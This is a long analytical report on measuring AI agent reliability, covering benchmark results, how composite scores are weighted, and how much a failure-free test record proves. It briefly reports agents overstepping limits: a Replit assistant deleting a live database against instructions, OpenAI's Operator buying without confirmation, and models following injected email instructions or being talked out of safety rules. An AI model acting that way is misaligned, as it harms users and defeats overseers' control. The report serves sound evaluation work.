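Safety has improved most clearly. Claude 3 Haiku completed 36% of the airline tasks without breaking a rule, compared with 94% for GPT-5.5 and 97% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The most common violation across all models was a wrong charge or refund, which is the error the online retailer needs to avoid.

Rabanser and colleagues describe most violations as low to moderate in severity, but GPT-5.5's violations on the airline tasks had an average weight of 0.6, slightly above the 0.5 they assign to medium severity. GAIA adds little evidence about violations because answering questions gives agents few chances to break the rules. Every agent had a compliance of at least 0.98 on it.

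The team also argues that its metrics could have given early warning of several public failures. In one, a coding assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to. In another, OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation. The argument is plausible, since the safety check looks for destructive and unauthorized actions. But the team didn't test those agents, and a benchmark can reveal such behavior only if its tasks allow it.

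### Evidence from newer models

The Princeton dashboard has no results for models released after May 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. Other organisations have tested some later models, but none of these tests covers all twelve metrics.

In *GPT-5.6 got smarter. Then it kept acting*, Toloka, a company that sells AI training data and evaluations, compared GPT-5.6 with GPT-5.5 using the same tasks, tools, grading and simulated users. The newer model had a lower pass rate and repeated its successes less reliably. Toloka ran the two models at different times, so it can't rule out that changes on OpenAI's servers affected the results. Even so, the comparison is a reason not to assume that an upgrade makes an agent more dependable.

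The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models guess when they don't know a fact. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of questions a model answered wrongly, instead of declining to answer, out of all the questions it failed to answer correctly. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), the firm put the rate at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026), it reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

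Suppose two models each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly. If the first answers 59% of the remaining 40 wrongly instead of declining, it would give about 24 wrong answers and decline 16 questions. At a rate of 4%, the second would give one or two wrong answers and decline the rest. The second model would be much easier to supervise, although both have the same accuracy. But these questions test factual knowledge, and a model that declines to guess a date may still issue a wrong refund without signaling any doubt.

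METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of tasks that agents can complete. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, researchers estimate how long each task takes a human expert, then fit a logistic curve for each agent that predicts its chance of success from that time. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which its predicted chance of success is 50%.

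In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The tasks mostly involve software. METR now estimates that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, down from about six and a half months in its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026).

A 50% success rate is far too low for unattended refunds, and requiring a higher rate shortens the horizon considerably. Suppose that halving the length of a task doubles the odds of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a 27-hour task would then have an 80% chance (odds of four to one) on a task of just under seven hours. It would reach 99% only on tasks of about 16 minutes. The actual slope differs between models, so these figures only illustrate how much the horizon depends on the required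 success rate.

### Would a capable enough agent be reliable anyway?

Rabanser and colleagues doubt that rapid model improvement will make separate reliability measurements unnecessary. They accept that an agent that never fails would not need them, but consider this irrelevant in practice because researchers keep designing harder benchmarks as models improve.

The newest results on difficult professional work come from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of 122 long tasks from 55 sub-industries. On the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, Gemini 4 Carbon passes 45.9% of the tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 passes 43.4% and GPT-6 Astra passes 42.6%. Each of these agents fails more than half of the tasks, so someone still needs to identify which ones it failed.

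The point about harder benchmarks is less convincing for a company that uses an agent for one fixed job. Refund requests, for example, don't become harder when models improve, so an agent could eventually handle almost all of them correctly. At some level of accuracy, the pattern of the remaining failures stops mattering. In their blog post, Rabanser and colleagues put that threshold at between 99.9% and 99.999% for unattended, high-stakes work. In 100,000 refunds, an agent would make 100 errors at 99.9% accuracy and one at 99.999%, compared with 1,000 at 99%.

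The team doubts that agents based on language models are on track to reach that level of reliability, but acknowledges that it could be wrong. If the trend in its first results continued in a straight line, agents would be perfectly reliable in about three years. The team rejects that forecast because it expects each tenfold reduction in unreliability to be about as hard as the last. Going from 99% to 99.9% would then take about as much work as going from 90% to 99%.

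METR's results give some reason to be more optimistic. In the illustration above, the length of task an agent completes 99% of the time grows in proportion to its time horizon, so it would also double every 3.6 months. But success on software tasks may not carry over to customer service. GPT-5.5 failed about a fifth of its runs on airline tasks that a trained employee could probably finish in minutes.

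Greater capability does not improve every aspect of reliability equally. Gemini 3.5 Flash solves far more GAIA questions than Gemini 2.5 Flash but is worse at distinguishing its successes from its failures. Among the strongest recent models, the rate of guessing ranges from 4% to 59%, which suggests that both general ability and developers' training choices matter.

The retailer might accept an agent that handles small refunds correctly 99.9% of the time and fails at random, because it can budget for the losses. Rare errors that expose customers' bank details would be harder to budget for.

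## How do the choice and weighting of components change the verdict?

The designer of a reliability score has to choose what to measure, how to put the measurements on a common scale, how much weight to give each one and how to combine them. Two designers who choose differently can reach opposite verdicts on an agent from the same test results. Few published scores come with evidence that these choices suit the decisions people make with the scores.

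### What three scores include

Rabanser and colleagues give equal weight to consistency, robustness and predictability, and report accuracy and safety separately.

The Composite Reliability Score also averages three components equally: calibration, robustness to altered questions (including rewrites designed to cause errors), and how well a model's uncertainty separates its wrong answers from its right ones. In *Beyond Hallucinations*, Salla, Saravanan and Kota (2026) designed the score for language models that answer questions and tested ten openly available models on five sets of questions.

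Credal's *Agent Reliability Score*, part of a commercial platform for AI agents, runs from 0 to 100 and so far targets agents that answer questions from a company's documents. Its six components are accuracy, consistency, the match between the documents an agent retrieves and those it cites, cost, response time, and efficiency in using tools.

| | Rabanser and colleagues | Salla and colleagues | Credal |
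|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | separate | no | yes |
| Consistency | yes | no | yes |
| Robustness | yes | yes | no |
| Confidence | yes | yes (two of three components) | no |
| Cost and speed | only how much they vary | no | yes |
| Rule-breaking | separate | no | no |
| Weights | equal | equal | unpublished |
| Cut-offs | none | 0.8 and 0.6 | 80, 60 and 40 |

A refund agent that always skipped the identity check could score well on all three headline numbers, unless the retailer's instructions for grading accuracy included that check.

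The choice of scale can matter as much as the choice of components. Falcon-7B, the worst-calibrated of the ten models, had an expected calibration error of 0.062. The Princeton formula subtracts the error from 1, which gives a calibration score of 0.94. Salla and colleagues divide the error by the largest error among the models tested, then subtract the result from 1, which gives Falcon-7B a score of 0. Their method also makes each model's score depend on the other models in the test. A model with an error of 0.031 gets 0.50, but would get 0.75 if the test included an eleventh model with an error of 0.124.

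Missing results can also distort the verdict, because Credal spreads the weight of any component without data over the others. Suppose the six components had equal weights, and an agent scored 80 each for accuracy, document matching and tool use, 90 each for cost and response time, and 30 for consistency. Its total would be 75, or "good". If the company ran each test only once, it would have no data on consistency, and the total would rise to 84, or "excellent". *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (Bousetouane, 2026) describes the ProofAgent Index, a score for deciding whether an agent is ready for release. If a required component lacks evidence, the index blocks the release until someone supplies it, rather than reweighting the other components.

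### Where the cut-offs come from

Salla and colleagues consider a score of 0.8 or more suitable for deployment with minimal supervision, 0.6 to 0.8 suitable for use with human oversight, and anything lower unsuitable for safety-critical settings. Credal calls 80 or more excellent, 60 to 79 good and 40 to 59 in need of improvement. Neither gives evidence for these boundaries. Justifying the 0.8 boundary would take more than accuracy and confidence on question sets. Someone would have to show that, under minimal supervision, models above it cause acceptably few failures and models below it cause too many.

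Bousetouane, who is affiliated with the company behind the ProofAgent Index, comes closer by testing whether agents with lower scores fail more often on tests that did not contribute to the score. Bousetouane reports that the index separates riskier agents from safer ones in healthcare and finance. That supports using it to rank agents, but a company would still need to decide how much risk it can accept.

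The published results for the Composite Reliability Score show that a cut-off can be fragile. Only one of the ten models, Mistral-8x22B, reaches the top band. Its scores of 0.91 for calibration, 0.78 for robustness and 0.73 for uncertainty average 0.81, and Salla and colleagues warn that a difference of 0.01 between models isn't statistically meaningful.

They also tried two other sets of weights, found that the models at the top and bottom kept their order, and take this as a sign that the score is stable. But under one of those sets (0.2 for calibration, 0.5 for robustness and 0.3 for uncertainty), Mistral-8x22B scores 0.79. It still ranks first but drops from minimal supervision to human oversight.

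The figures also contain apparent errors that change the verdicts. Mistral-7B's three components average 0.58, which would put it in the lowest band, but its published total is 0.63. The totals for the two lowest-ranked models are also higher than their components allow. Mistral-8x22B's published calibration error is 0.031, so the paper's formula gives a calibration score of 0.50 instead of 0.91. This lowers its total to 0.67, or to 0.70 using the smaller error that remains after statistical correction. On these numbers, none of the ten models would qualify for minimal supervision.

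### How weights change a ranking

*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) proposes a score for business agents that combines cost, response time, task success, policy adherence and reliability over repeated runs. Each component has a default weight of 0.2. For financial services, the paper suggests raising reliability to 0.4 and policy adherence to 0.3.

Of the six agents in the paper's results, ReAct-GPT-o3 had the lowest task success and the lowest reliability, but it was fast and cost a quarter as much as Plan-Execute. With equal weights, which are the default, ReAct-GPT-o3 scores 0.80 and Plan-Execute 0.74, so a company that accepted the default would choose the less reliable agent. With the financial weights, and the remaining 0.3 split equally, Plan-Execute scores 0.74 and ReAct-GPT-o3 0.73.

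Designers disagree widely about how much safety should count. *AgentAudit* (Nag, Sachita and colleagues, 2026) combines ten components and gives security a weight of 0.08. It gives 0.15 each to preserving the user's instructions and to receiving correct results from tools, because a failure in either spoils every later step. *AgentCanary* (2026), another framework for testing agents' security, gives the largest weight to whether the agent prevented a harmful outcome. This is the only component that counts in tasks where the danger comes from the agent's own mistakes.

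Using equal weights is itself a judgment that a loss of 0.1 is equally bad on every component. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026) calls equal weights defensible for surveying a field, but argues that a company choosing a product should use weights that suit its own work.

*Capital Markets LLM Reliability Score (CM-LRS)* (Ahuja, 2026) lists five ways to weight the components of a reliability score. Two ask experts to compare the components, and two derive weights from how the component scores vary, which may have little to do with importance. The fifth, which Ahuja considers the most rigorous, records whether human reviewers accept or reject each output, then uses regression to find which components predict their decisions.

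The refund retailer already has such records, because employees approve or reject every proposed refund. It could check which components best predict the rejections and weight those more heavily. But the weights would be less reliable if employees reviewed refunds carelessly, and they wouldn't reflect a disaster that has never happened.

### Why a weighted average can hide a critical failure

Better weights reduce this problem but can't remove it. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, proves that any weighted average can rank one system above another that is better on the most important component. The paper is about software that reads invoices and bank statements, where a misplaced decimal point matters far more than a misspelled word, but the proof applies to weighted averages in any field.

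Let q₁ to q_K be a system's results on K components, each between 0 and 1, and let the weights w₁ to w_K be positive and add up to 1. The score is

S = w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + … + w_Kq_K

System A gets 0 on the critical component j and 1 on every other component, so its score is 1 − w_j, where w_j is the weight of j. System B gets b on every component, so its score is b. Because w_j is less than 1, b can be above 0 but below 1 − w_j. A then has the higher score even though B is better on the critical component.

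When a reliability score averages three equally weighted components, system A, which scores 1 on the first two and 0 on the third, gets 0.67 overall. System B, which scores 0.6 on all three, gets 0.60. If the third component were the share of refunds that follow company policy, system A would rank first even though none of its refunds followed the policy.

A larger weight on the critical component makes such cases rarer. If its weight were 0.9, system A would score 0.1 and could outrank only agents with very poor results. The proof shows that masking is always possible, but it doesn't show how often masking happens among real agents, whose strengths and weaknesses often go together.

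### Other ways to combine the same results

A geometric mean is the nth root of the product of n results, so one very low result pulls down the whole score. The score can also be just the lowest result. A hard constraint is a requirement that an agent must meet whatever its other results. The table adds a system C, which is excellent on two components and poor on the critical third. The hard constraint here is a result of at least 0.5 on the third component.

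| Rule | A: (1, 1, 0) | B: (0.6, 0.6, 0.6) | C: (1, 1, 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Hard constraint, then arithmetic mean | fails | 0.60 | fails |

A fails under the geometric mean, but C still ranks above B. An agent with perfect scores on the other two components would beat B with any score above 0.216 on the critical one. Bousetouane uses a geometric mean in the ProofAgent Index and acknowledges that it limits this kind of compensation but does not eliminate it, so the index also caps the score of any agent with a serious defect, such as a critical safety failure.

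The minimum ranks all three systems correctly on the critical component, but it ignores everything else, so (0.6, 0.6, 0.6) and (1, 1, 0.6) would get the same score. It is also sensitive to measurement error. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that one badly calibrated component can decide the result, and therefore prefers a geometric mean. If an agent's true result on each of three components is 0.8, and each measurement has random error with a standard deviation of 0.05, the lowest measurement will average about 0.76. This underestimate grows with the number of components.

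*Willful Disobedience* (2026) combines two of these rules in a tool for finding failures in agents' trajectories. The tool's score is the lower of the weighted average and the lowest result on any critical component. Strong results elsewhere can therefore make up for a minor weakness, but not for a low result on a critical component.

The rule for combining components makes little difference for agents that score similarly on all of them. With a geometric mean, GPT-5.2's R on the airline tasks would be 0.80 instead of 0.81.

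A cap can stop high results elsewhere from hiding a serious weakness, but it also means that a tiny change in one result can cause a large drop in the overall score. Nag and colleagues cap an agent's score on a task at 30 out of 100 if its result for security, faithfulness to tool outputs or execution is 29.9 or lower. An agent with 30 for security and 100 for everything else would score 94.4. If its security result fell by 0.1, its score would fall to 30. The choice of cutoff therefore affects this agent's score much more than security's weight of 0.08 does.

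Averaging can also undo a cap, so a cap limits the final score only if it is applied after the last average. When Nag and colleagues tested five models on nine tasks, GPT-5 hit the cap on two. In one, the tester had hidden malicious instructions in an email, and in the other, the user tried to talk the agent out of its safety rules. GPT-5 scored at least 90 on the other seven tasks, so its overall average was still 80.6. Nag and colleagues ran each task once and used another of the tested models as the judge, so the results are weak evidence about GPT-5 itself, but averaging would weaken a cap in the same way with better data.

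### How expected severity hides rare disasters

The safety score that Rabanser and colleagues report separately is also an average: 1 minus the frequency of violations times their average severity. Three very different agents can get the same score:

- high-severity violations in 1% of tasks: 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99
- medium-severity violations in 2% of tasks: 1 − 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.99
- low-severity violations in 4% of tasks: 1 − 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.99

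Over 10,000 requests, the first agent might destroy data 100 times, while the third would make 400 small mistakes, and few companies would consider the two equally acceptable.

Part of the problem is the severity scale, on which the worst violation counts only four times as much as a minor one. Deleting one customer's record and deleting the entire database could both get the maximum weight of 1. Exposure of personal data is also labeled inconsistently, as high severity in the judge's instructions but as medium in the conversion to weights. If it counted as high, an agent that exposed personal data in 2% of tasks would score 0.98 instead of 0.99.

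The retailer could make the scale more realistic by estimating losses in dollars, so that a leak of bank details counted thousands of times as much as a small refund error. But even an accurate average doesn't show how the losses are distributed. An agent that loses $1,000 in 1% of tasks and an agent that loses $1 million in 0.001% of tasks both have an expected loss of $10 per task. The retailer can budget for the first kind of loss, but a single loss of the second kind might bankrupt it. To tell the agents apart, the retailer would need to measure how often each one causes a loss too large for the business to absorb.

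### Why the Princeton team keeps safety out of the average

Rabanser and colleagues exclude safety from R because the most harmful violations are rare, and an average would overstate the safety of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%. They treat any decline in the safety metrics as a breach of a hard constraint.

GPT-5.2's results support leaving safety out of the overall score. If safety were a fourth equal component, the model's overall score on the airline tasks would rise from 0.81 to 0.85, although it broke a rule in about one task in twenty. Because violations are rare, almost any agent gets a high safety score, so including it would raise most totals and shrink the differences between agents.

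The drawback is that someone who reads only R learns nothing about broken rules. An agent could start breaking a rule in every task, and R would stay the same as long as the agent did so consistently and its success rate and confidence didn't change. The team acknowledges that R is incomplete and plans to look for a sound way to include safety. For now, its hard constraint has no minimum level, so a company has to choose one. The company should also look at the most severe violations directly, because the separate safety score can hide them.

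### One number or a profile

The case for a single number is largely practical. *The role of composite indices in international economic diplomacy* (Charles, 2022) quotes the OECD's view that people value composite indicators, despite their many deficiencies, because they put a lot of information into a form a general audience can easily understand. Ranking agents also requires weighing the components against each other, because if one agent is more consistent and another more robust, their profiles alone don't show which is better overall.

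A number is also easy to track. Credal charts an agent's score across past test runs, so a company can see how changing the agent's instructions or documents affects the score. A sudden drop is a good reason to investigate even if nobody can justify the exact weights, because the same weights apply before and after the change.

But a steady score can hide changes that cancel out. If an update lowers an agent's consistency by 0.09 and raises its robustness by the same amount, R stays the same. The retailer would see no change in the score, even though customers with identical requests had started to get different answers.

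A profile also shows what needs fixing. In the AgentAudit tests, two of the weaker models, Sarvam 105B and Llama 3.3 70B, averaged 57.6 and 45.7. Nag and colleagues found that Sarvam 105B understood and carried out unsafe instructions in four of the nine tasks. Llama 3.3 70B did so in two, but in five others it avoided harm only because it failed to understand the task. Sarvam 105B therefore needs better safeguards, while Llama 3.3 70B needs more ability, which might make it more dangerous.

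All three scores compared at the start of this section come with results for their components, so companies can usually have both. It is harder to decide whether the overall score or the component results should be the basis for expanding an agent's use.

### Ranking only the agents that meet every requirement

Lonkar argues that a score may rank systems that have met every critical requirement but should not determine whether they have met them. *ADMITBench* (2026), a framework for judging the advice that language models give to industrial operators, applies this rule strictly. Advice that fails any essential check gets no overall score, so readers aren't tempted to compare it with advice that passed. Ahuja recommends a looser rule for financial work, which requires an average of at least 4 out of 5 and no component below 3.

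This approach prevents the masking in Lonkar's proof, as long as the requirements are set on the right measures. All three agents described above would meet a minimum safety score of 0.99, but a limit on the share of tasks with high-severity violations would distinguish them.

Setting minimums also moves the difficult judgment from the weights to the minimums. Ahuja's 3 out of 5 has no more evidence behind it than the Composite Reliability Score's 0.8. But a minimum for one kind of failure is easier to justify, because a company can relate it to something it knows. The retailer can work out from its accounts how many wrong refunds it can afford, but not what R should be.

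Strict requirements can also reject good agents. If an acceptable agent has a 95% chance of passing each of ten independent checks, it has only a 60% chance of passing them all. This is a reason to reserve strict requirements for failures that the company can't tolerate, and to let the other components offset each other.

*READY or Not* (2026) proposes choosing a reliability target first and then finding the cheapest combination of agent and human review that meets it. Sometimes no combination does. The paper's medical example assumes that reviewers are right 90% of the time, and the agent alone never does better, so no combination can exceed 90%. A weighted average would still have ranked one option first, but if the company needs 95%, it is more useful to know that none of the options is good enough.

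Requirements matter more than rankings for the refund decision, because the retailer has one agent and needs to decide whether to let it issue refunds without approval. The agent could outscore other agents and still not be safe enough. A ranking would become useful later if the retailer had to choose between two versions that both met its requirements.

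## How much does a record without failures prove?

Suppose the retailer sets a limit of one wrong refund in every 100, based on what it can afford. It tests the agent on ten refunds, and the agent gets all ten right. The retailer now has a clean record, meaning a series of runs with no observed failures. But an agent that got one refund in five wrong would have about an 11% chance of producing the same record (0.8^10), so ten clean runs can't show that the agent meets the limit.

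### What a clean record rules out

If an agent fails each run with probability e, and the runs are independent, the chance of N clean runs in a row is (1 − e)^N. Evaluators often look for the failure rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − e)^N = 0.05, so e = 1 − 0.05^(1/N)

For ten runs without a failure, e is 25.9%. An agent with a higher failure rate would have less than a 5% chance of ten clean runs, so the evaluator rules out those higher rates at 95% confidence. Every rate up to 25.9% remains possible. Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, use this figure to criticise a common rule that lets an agent act unattended after ten clean approvals. They point out that an agent with a 25% failure rate can look the same as a flawless one after only ten runs.

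There is a shortcut for longer records. Taking logarithms of both sides gives N × ln(1 − e) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When e is small, ln(1 − e) is close to −e, so

e ≈ 3 / N

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean runs, the highest failure rate still possible is about 1%. The table gives the exact number of runs needed to rule out several failure rates, and how that number grows if one run fails:

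| Failure rate to rule out | Runs needed with no failures | Runs needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |
| 0.001% | about 299,600 | about 474,400 |

The last two rows correspond to the 99.9% and 99.999% reliability that Rabanser and colleagues suggest for unattended, high-stakes work. Their scores are based on far fewer benchmark runs than those levels require. Five runs of each of the 26 airline tasks make 130 runs. Even if all 130 had been independent and free of failures, a failure rate of 2.3% would still have been possible.

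The 95% describes how often the method goes wrong, and a company that applies it to many agents will eventually approve a bad one. If 100 agents each fail at exactly the highest tolerable rate, about five will still produce a failure-free record of the required length.

### The chance that the next run fails

The 25.9% is easy to mistake for the chance that the eleventh refund will be wrong. That chance depends on what the retailer believed before the test. If it considered every failure rate from 0% to 100% equally likely, Bayes' theorem gives the chance of a failure on the next run as

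1 / (N + 2)

which is 1/12, or 8.3%, after ten clean runs. The same calculation gives a 57% chance that the agent's true failure rate is above 5% (0.95^11). Few companies would start from such a pessimistic assumption, which gives even odds that the agent fails more than half the time. But a company that starts with a better opinion of its agent needs evidence for it.

Some systems turn a track record into a cautious trust score instead. Jlassi, Hasan and Chehab (2026), in *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, do this for agents that write to a shared memory, using the lower end of the Wilson interval, a standard range for an unknown proportion. When all n results are correct, the formula simplifies to

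lower bound = n / (n + z²)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Ten correct results out of ten give 10 / 13.84, or about 0.72, and 100 out of 100 give 0.96. The score therefore rises as evidence accumulates, whereas the raw success rate is 100% in both cases.

The choice of formula matters most for very good records. The simplest textbook interval estimates the spread of results from the data. Ten successes in ten attempts show no spread, so its lower bound on the success rate is 100%. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) rejects such approximations for safety testing because they perform badly when the failure rate is close to 0% or 100%. It uses the exact Clopper-Pearson bound, which gives the same 25.9% upper bound on the failure rate as the calculation above and also works for records that contain failures.

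### Why real records prove less

All of these formulas assume that each run is an independent trial. GS and colleagues can arrange this in a simulator by resetting it and drawing new random conditions before every run, but runs in live use are not reset this way.

If the retailer's order database is out of date on one day in five, and the agent gets every refund wrong on those days and every refund right on the others, its failure rate is 20%. A test of 1,000 refunds on a single day would still have an 80% chance of showing no failures, because the 1,000 runs amount to one observation of the database. In a milder case, where runs succeed or fail together in groups of ten, 300 runs without a failure would count as only 30 independent runs, and the highest failure rate still possible would be 9.5% instead of 1%.

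Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, study this problem with a model in which the chance of failure depends on whether the previous run failed. In some of their scenarios, a clean record justifies less confidence than a record with a few failures. This can happen because a clean record is compatible with long stretches of success followed by long stretches of failure, while a few isolated failures are evidence against such clusters. Salako and Zhao also find conditions in which assuming independence does little harm, so Taneja and Weber's claim that dependence between runs can only increase the evidence needed is slightly too strong. But a company can't tell which case applies without knowing how its agent's failures cluster, and a clean record contains no failures to examine.

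The runs also have to resemble the work the agent will do. Littlewood and Strigini stress in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) that the same program can be much more reliable for one user than for another, and that nobody had a method for converting a result from one environment to another. If the retailer has 1,000 clean refunds and only ten of them involved gift cards, the record is consistent with a failure rate of up to 25.9% for gift-card orders.

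Updates cause a similar problem. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of self-driving cars, treats the failure rate as new and unknown after a major software update or a move to another country. Littlewood and Strigini note that even a fix can make software worse by any amount, so the only way to become confident in it seems to be to run the software for a long time afterwards without seeing a failure.

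An earlier version's record may still count as evidence about a new version. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe methods for using that evidence if the assessor can justify the belief that the new version is an improvement. For AI agents this belief needs testing, since GPT-5.6 repeated its successes less reliably than GPT-5.5 in Toloka's comparison. Jlassi and colleagues use a blunter method, in which an agent's trust score moves halfway back to a neutral 0.5 every 30 days, and an agent trusted in coding starts again from 0.5 in medicine.

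### When a reviewer has removed the failures

The retailer's largest record is probably its list of completed refunds, all of which an employee approved. In the earlier example, the employees' checks cut the share of wrong refunds from 2% to 0.2%. There is then a 36% chance that 500 completed refunds contain no errors, and the retailer would conclude from an error-free series of that length that the failure rate is below 0.6%. Without review, the agent would have about a 0.004% chance of getting 500 refunds right in a row.

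Taneja and Weber consider the reviewer's effect on the record a more serious problem than correlation. In their system, an agent earns the right to act alone through an unbroken series of approved actions, and a rejection resets the count to zero. The final series therefore contains only actions that a person approved. They argue that if the reviewer was catching the bad cases, a clean run is evidence about the reviewer, and they know of no way to work out the agent's own failure rate from the approvals alone.

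A company can do better if it also keeps the rejected proposals and counts them as failures. This count would still omit any errors the reviewer missed, so someone would need to check a sample of the approved refunds independently. Developers of self-driving cars have the same difficulty, because a trained operator takes over when the car seems about to fail. *Driving to Safety*, a report by Kalra and Paddock (2016) from the research organisation RAND, says developers can analyse each takeover afterwards to judge whether the car would have crashed on its own. This kind of check is easier for refunds, because an employee can usually establish whether a rejected refund was really wrong. For driving, Salako and Muhammad caution that a simulation of what the car would have done depends on the model behind it and may not settle the question.

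### From one run to long use

A low failure rate per action can still produce frequent failures over a long task. If an agent completes each step with probability 0.95, and one failed step ruins the task, its chance of completing 20 steps is

0.95^20 ≈ 0.36

To complete 95% of such tasks, it would need to succeed at about 99.7% of the steps. This calculation is too pessimistic for agents that notice and correct their mistakes, and too optimistic if an early mistake makes later ones more likely. These errors are a reason to test whole tasks where possible instead of multiplying single-step results.

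By the same arithmetic, an agent that rarely fails is still likely to fail at some point in a long series of tasks. Taneja and Weber calculate that an agent with a failure rate of 0.5% has a 99.3% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 unattended actions, and will fail five times on average. A retailer that has ruled out failure rates above 1% with 299 clean refunds could still face up to 100 wrong refunds in the next 10,000.

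Littlewood and Strigini give a useful rule for how far into the future a clean record reaches. If an observer starts with no prior knowledge, and a system has run for a time t₀ without failing, the chance that it runs for a further time t without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 clean refunds, the odds of another 1,000 are about even. The chance of another 10,000 is about 9%.

### What a failed attempt erases

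Some safety tests check whether an agent can do something dangerous, such as set up its own computing infrastructure or acquire resources without permission, so success is the dangerous outcome. These tasks are long and agents rarely complete them, so evaluators divide each task into milestones and start the agent from a prepared state at each one. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) work out how much risk remains when the agent fails every time.

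Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues apply their method to a published test of two early Gemini models, in which each model failed all ten attempts at each of four milestones. If the chance of passing is the same at every milestone, a model with an 8.8% chance would still fail all forty attempts 2.5% of the time (0.912^40), so 8.8% is the upper bound at 97.5% confidence. The researchers then ask how many attempts the agent could make in real use before its chance of passing all four milestones exceeded 1%. Each try at a single milestone counts as one attempt.

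The answer depends on what happens after a failure. If each failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it has to pass four milestones in a row. The probability of doing so from any given starting point is 0.088^4, or about 0.00006, and a series of B attempts contains B − 3 possible starting points. The total risk is therefore at most

(B − 3) × 0.00006

which stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts. If the agent keeps every milestone it has passed, the four successes can fall anywhere in the series. Ten attempts contain 210 different sets of four, and the risk is already about 0.8%. An eleventh attempt takes it above 1%. So the same 40 failures support the 1% limit for 169 attempts in one case and for only ten in the other.

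The gap widens with further use. While the risk is small, doubling the number of attempts roughly doubles the risk if failure erases the agent's progress, but multiplies it by about 16 if the agent keeps its progress through four milestones.

The retailer could face either situation. To steal a refund, a fraudster might have to get past the identity check, change the account's email address, change the bank details and then collect the payment. If the agent cancels changes when a conversation ends without a verified request, the fraudster has to complete all four steps in one conversation. If a changed email address stays changed, the fraudster can come back the next day and work on the bank details. Testing each step separately, on an account where the earlier steps are already done, would give the same results for both designs.

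These limits hold only if the agent has no shortcut past a milestone and its chance of passing one is never higher in real use than in the test, whatever has happened before. An agent or a fraudster that learns from its failures could break the second condition. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also cite research in which milestone tests underestimated how often agents completed whole tasks.

### Why very low failure rates are so hard to demonstrate

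Engineers encountered the limits of clean records long before AI agents existed. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a flight system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour mission must be at most one in a billion. A system that just meets this requirement fails on average once in 10 billion hours. Testers running one copy would expect to wait 1.14 million years to see a failure, and even with 10,000 copies running at once they would expect to wait 114 years.

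Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion in the same year. By their rule, an observer without prior knowledge must see a system run for a billion hours without failure before giving it even odds of running for another billion. Finding and fixing faults doesn't avoid the problem, because the faults that appear often are fixed first and the rest take longer to find. In one military-style command and control system, reaching an average of 289 time units between failures took 22 times that average in testing, and reaching an average of 1,054 took 70 times the new average. Littlewood and Strigini also cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of operation.

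Kalra and Paddock applied the calculation to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so by the rule of three a self-driving car would need to drive about 275 million miles (3 / 0.0000000109) without a death to show at 95% confidence that it is no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Self-driving cars will eventually kill someone, however, and measuring a death rate near the human one to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Strigini (2021) commented that the result was "not news" after the work of 1993.

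One reply is to measure crashes, which are more common than deaths. Bishop (2016) suggested this in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, since seat belts and airbags will still keep most crashes from being fatal. About a million miles without a crash would then be enough, or one year of ordinary driving for 100 cars. Kalra and Paddock agree that a few million miles could demonstrate acceptable crash and injury rates. But inferring death rates from crash rates assumes that self-driving cars have the same mix of mild and severe crashes as people do, which may not be true of a new kind of driver.

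The retailer can gather enough evidence about its most common error, wrong refunds, more easily than a car maker can about crashes. At 10,000 requests a week, it could collect the 2,995 clean runs needed to rule out a 0.1% rate of wrong refunds in about two days, and the 300,000 needed for 0.001% in 30 weeks. But if it could tolerate only one leak of customers' bank details in 10 million requests, it would need 30 million clean runs, which would take 58 years. It could count near misses, such as the agent opening the wrong customer's file, but would have to assume that the ratio of leaks to near misses stays constant.

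### Using evidence from before the test

Littlewood and Strigini's figure of a billion hours is for an observer who knows nothing beforehand, but engineers usually know something, which may come from simple designs, mathematical proofs or years of experience with similar products. Conservative Bayesian inference is a family of methods for combining such knowledge with test results. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, such as "90% confident that the failure rate is below one in 10 million", and then derives the most pessimistic conclusion compatible with those beliefs and the test results.

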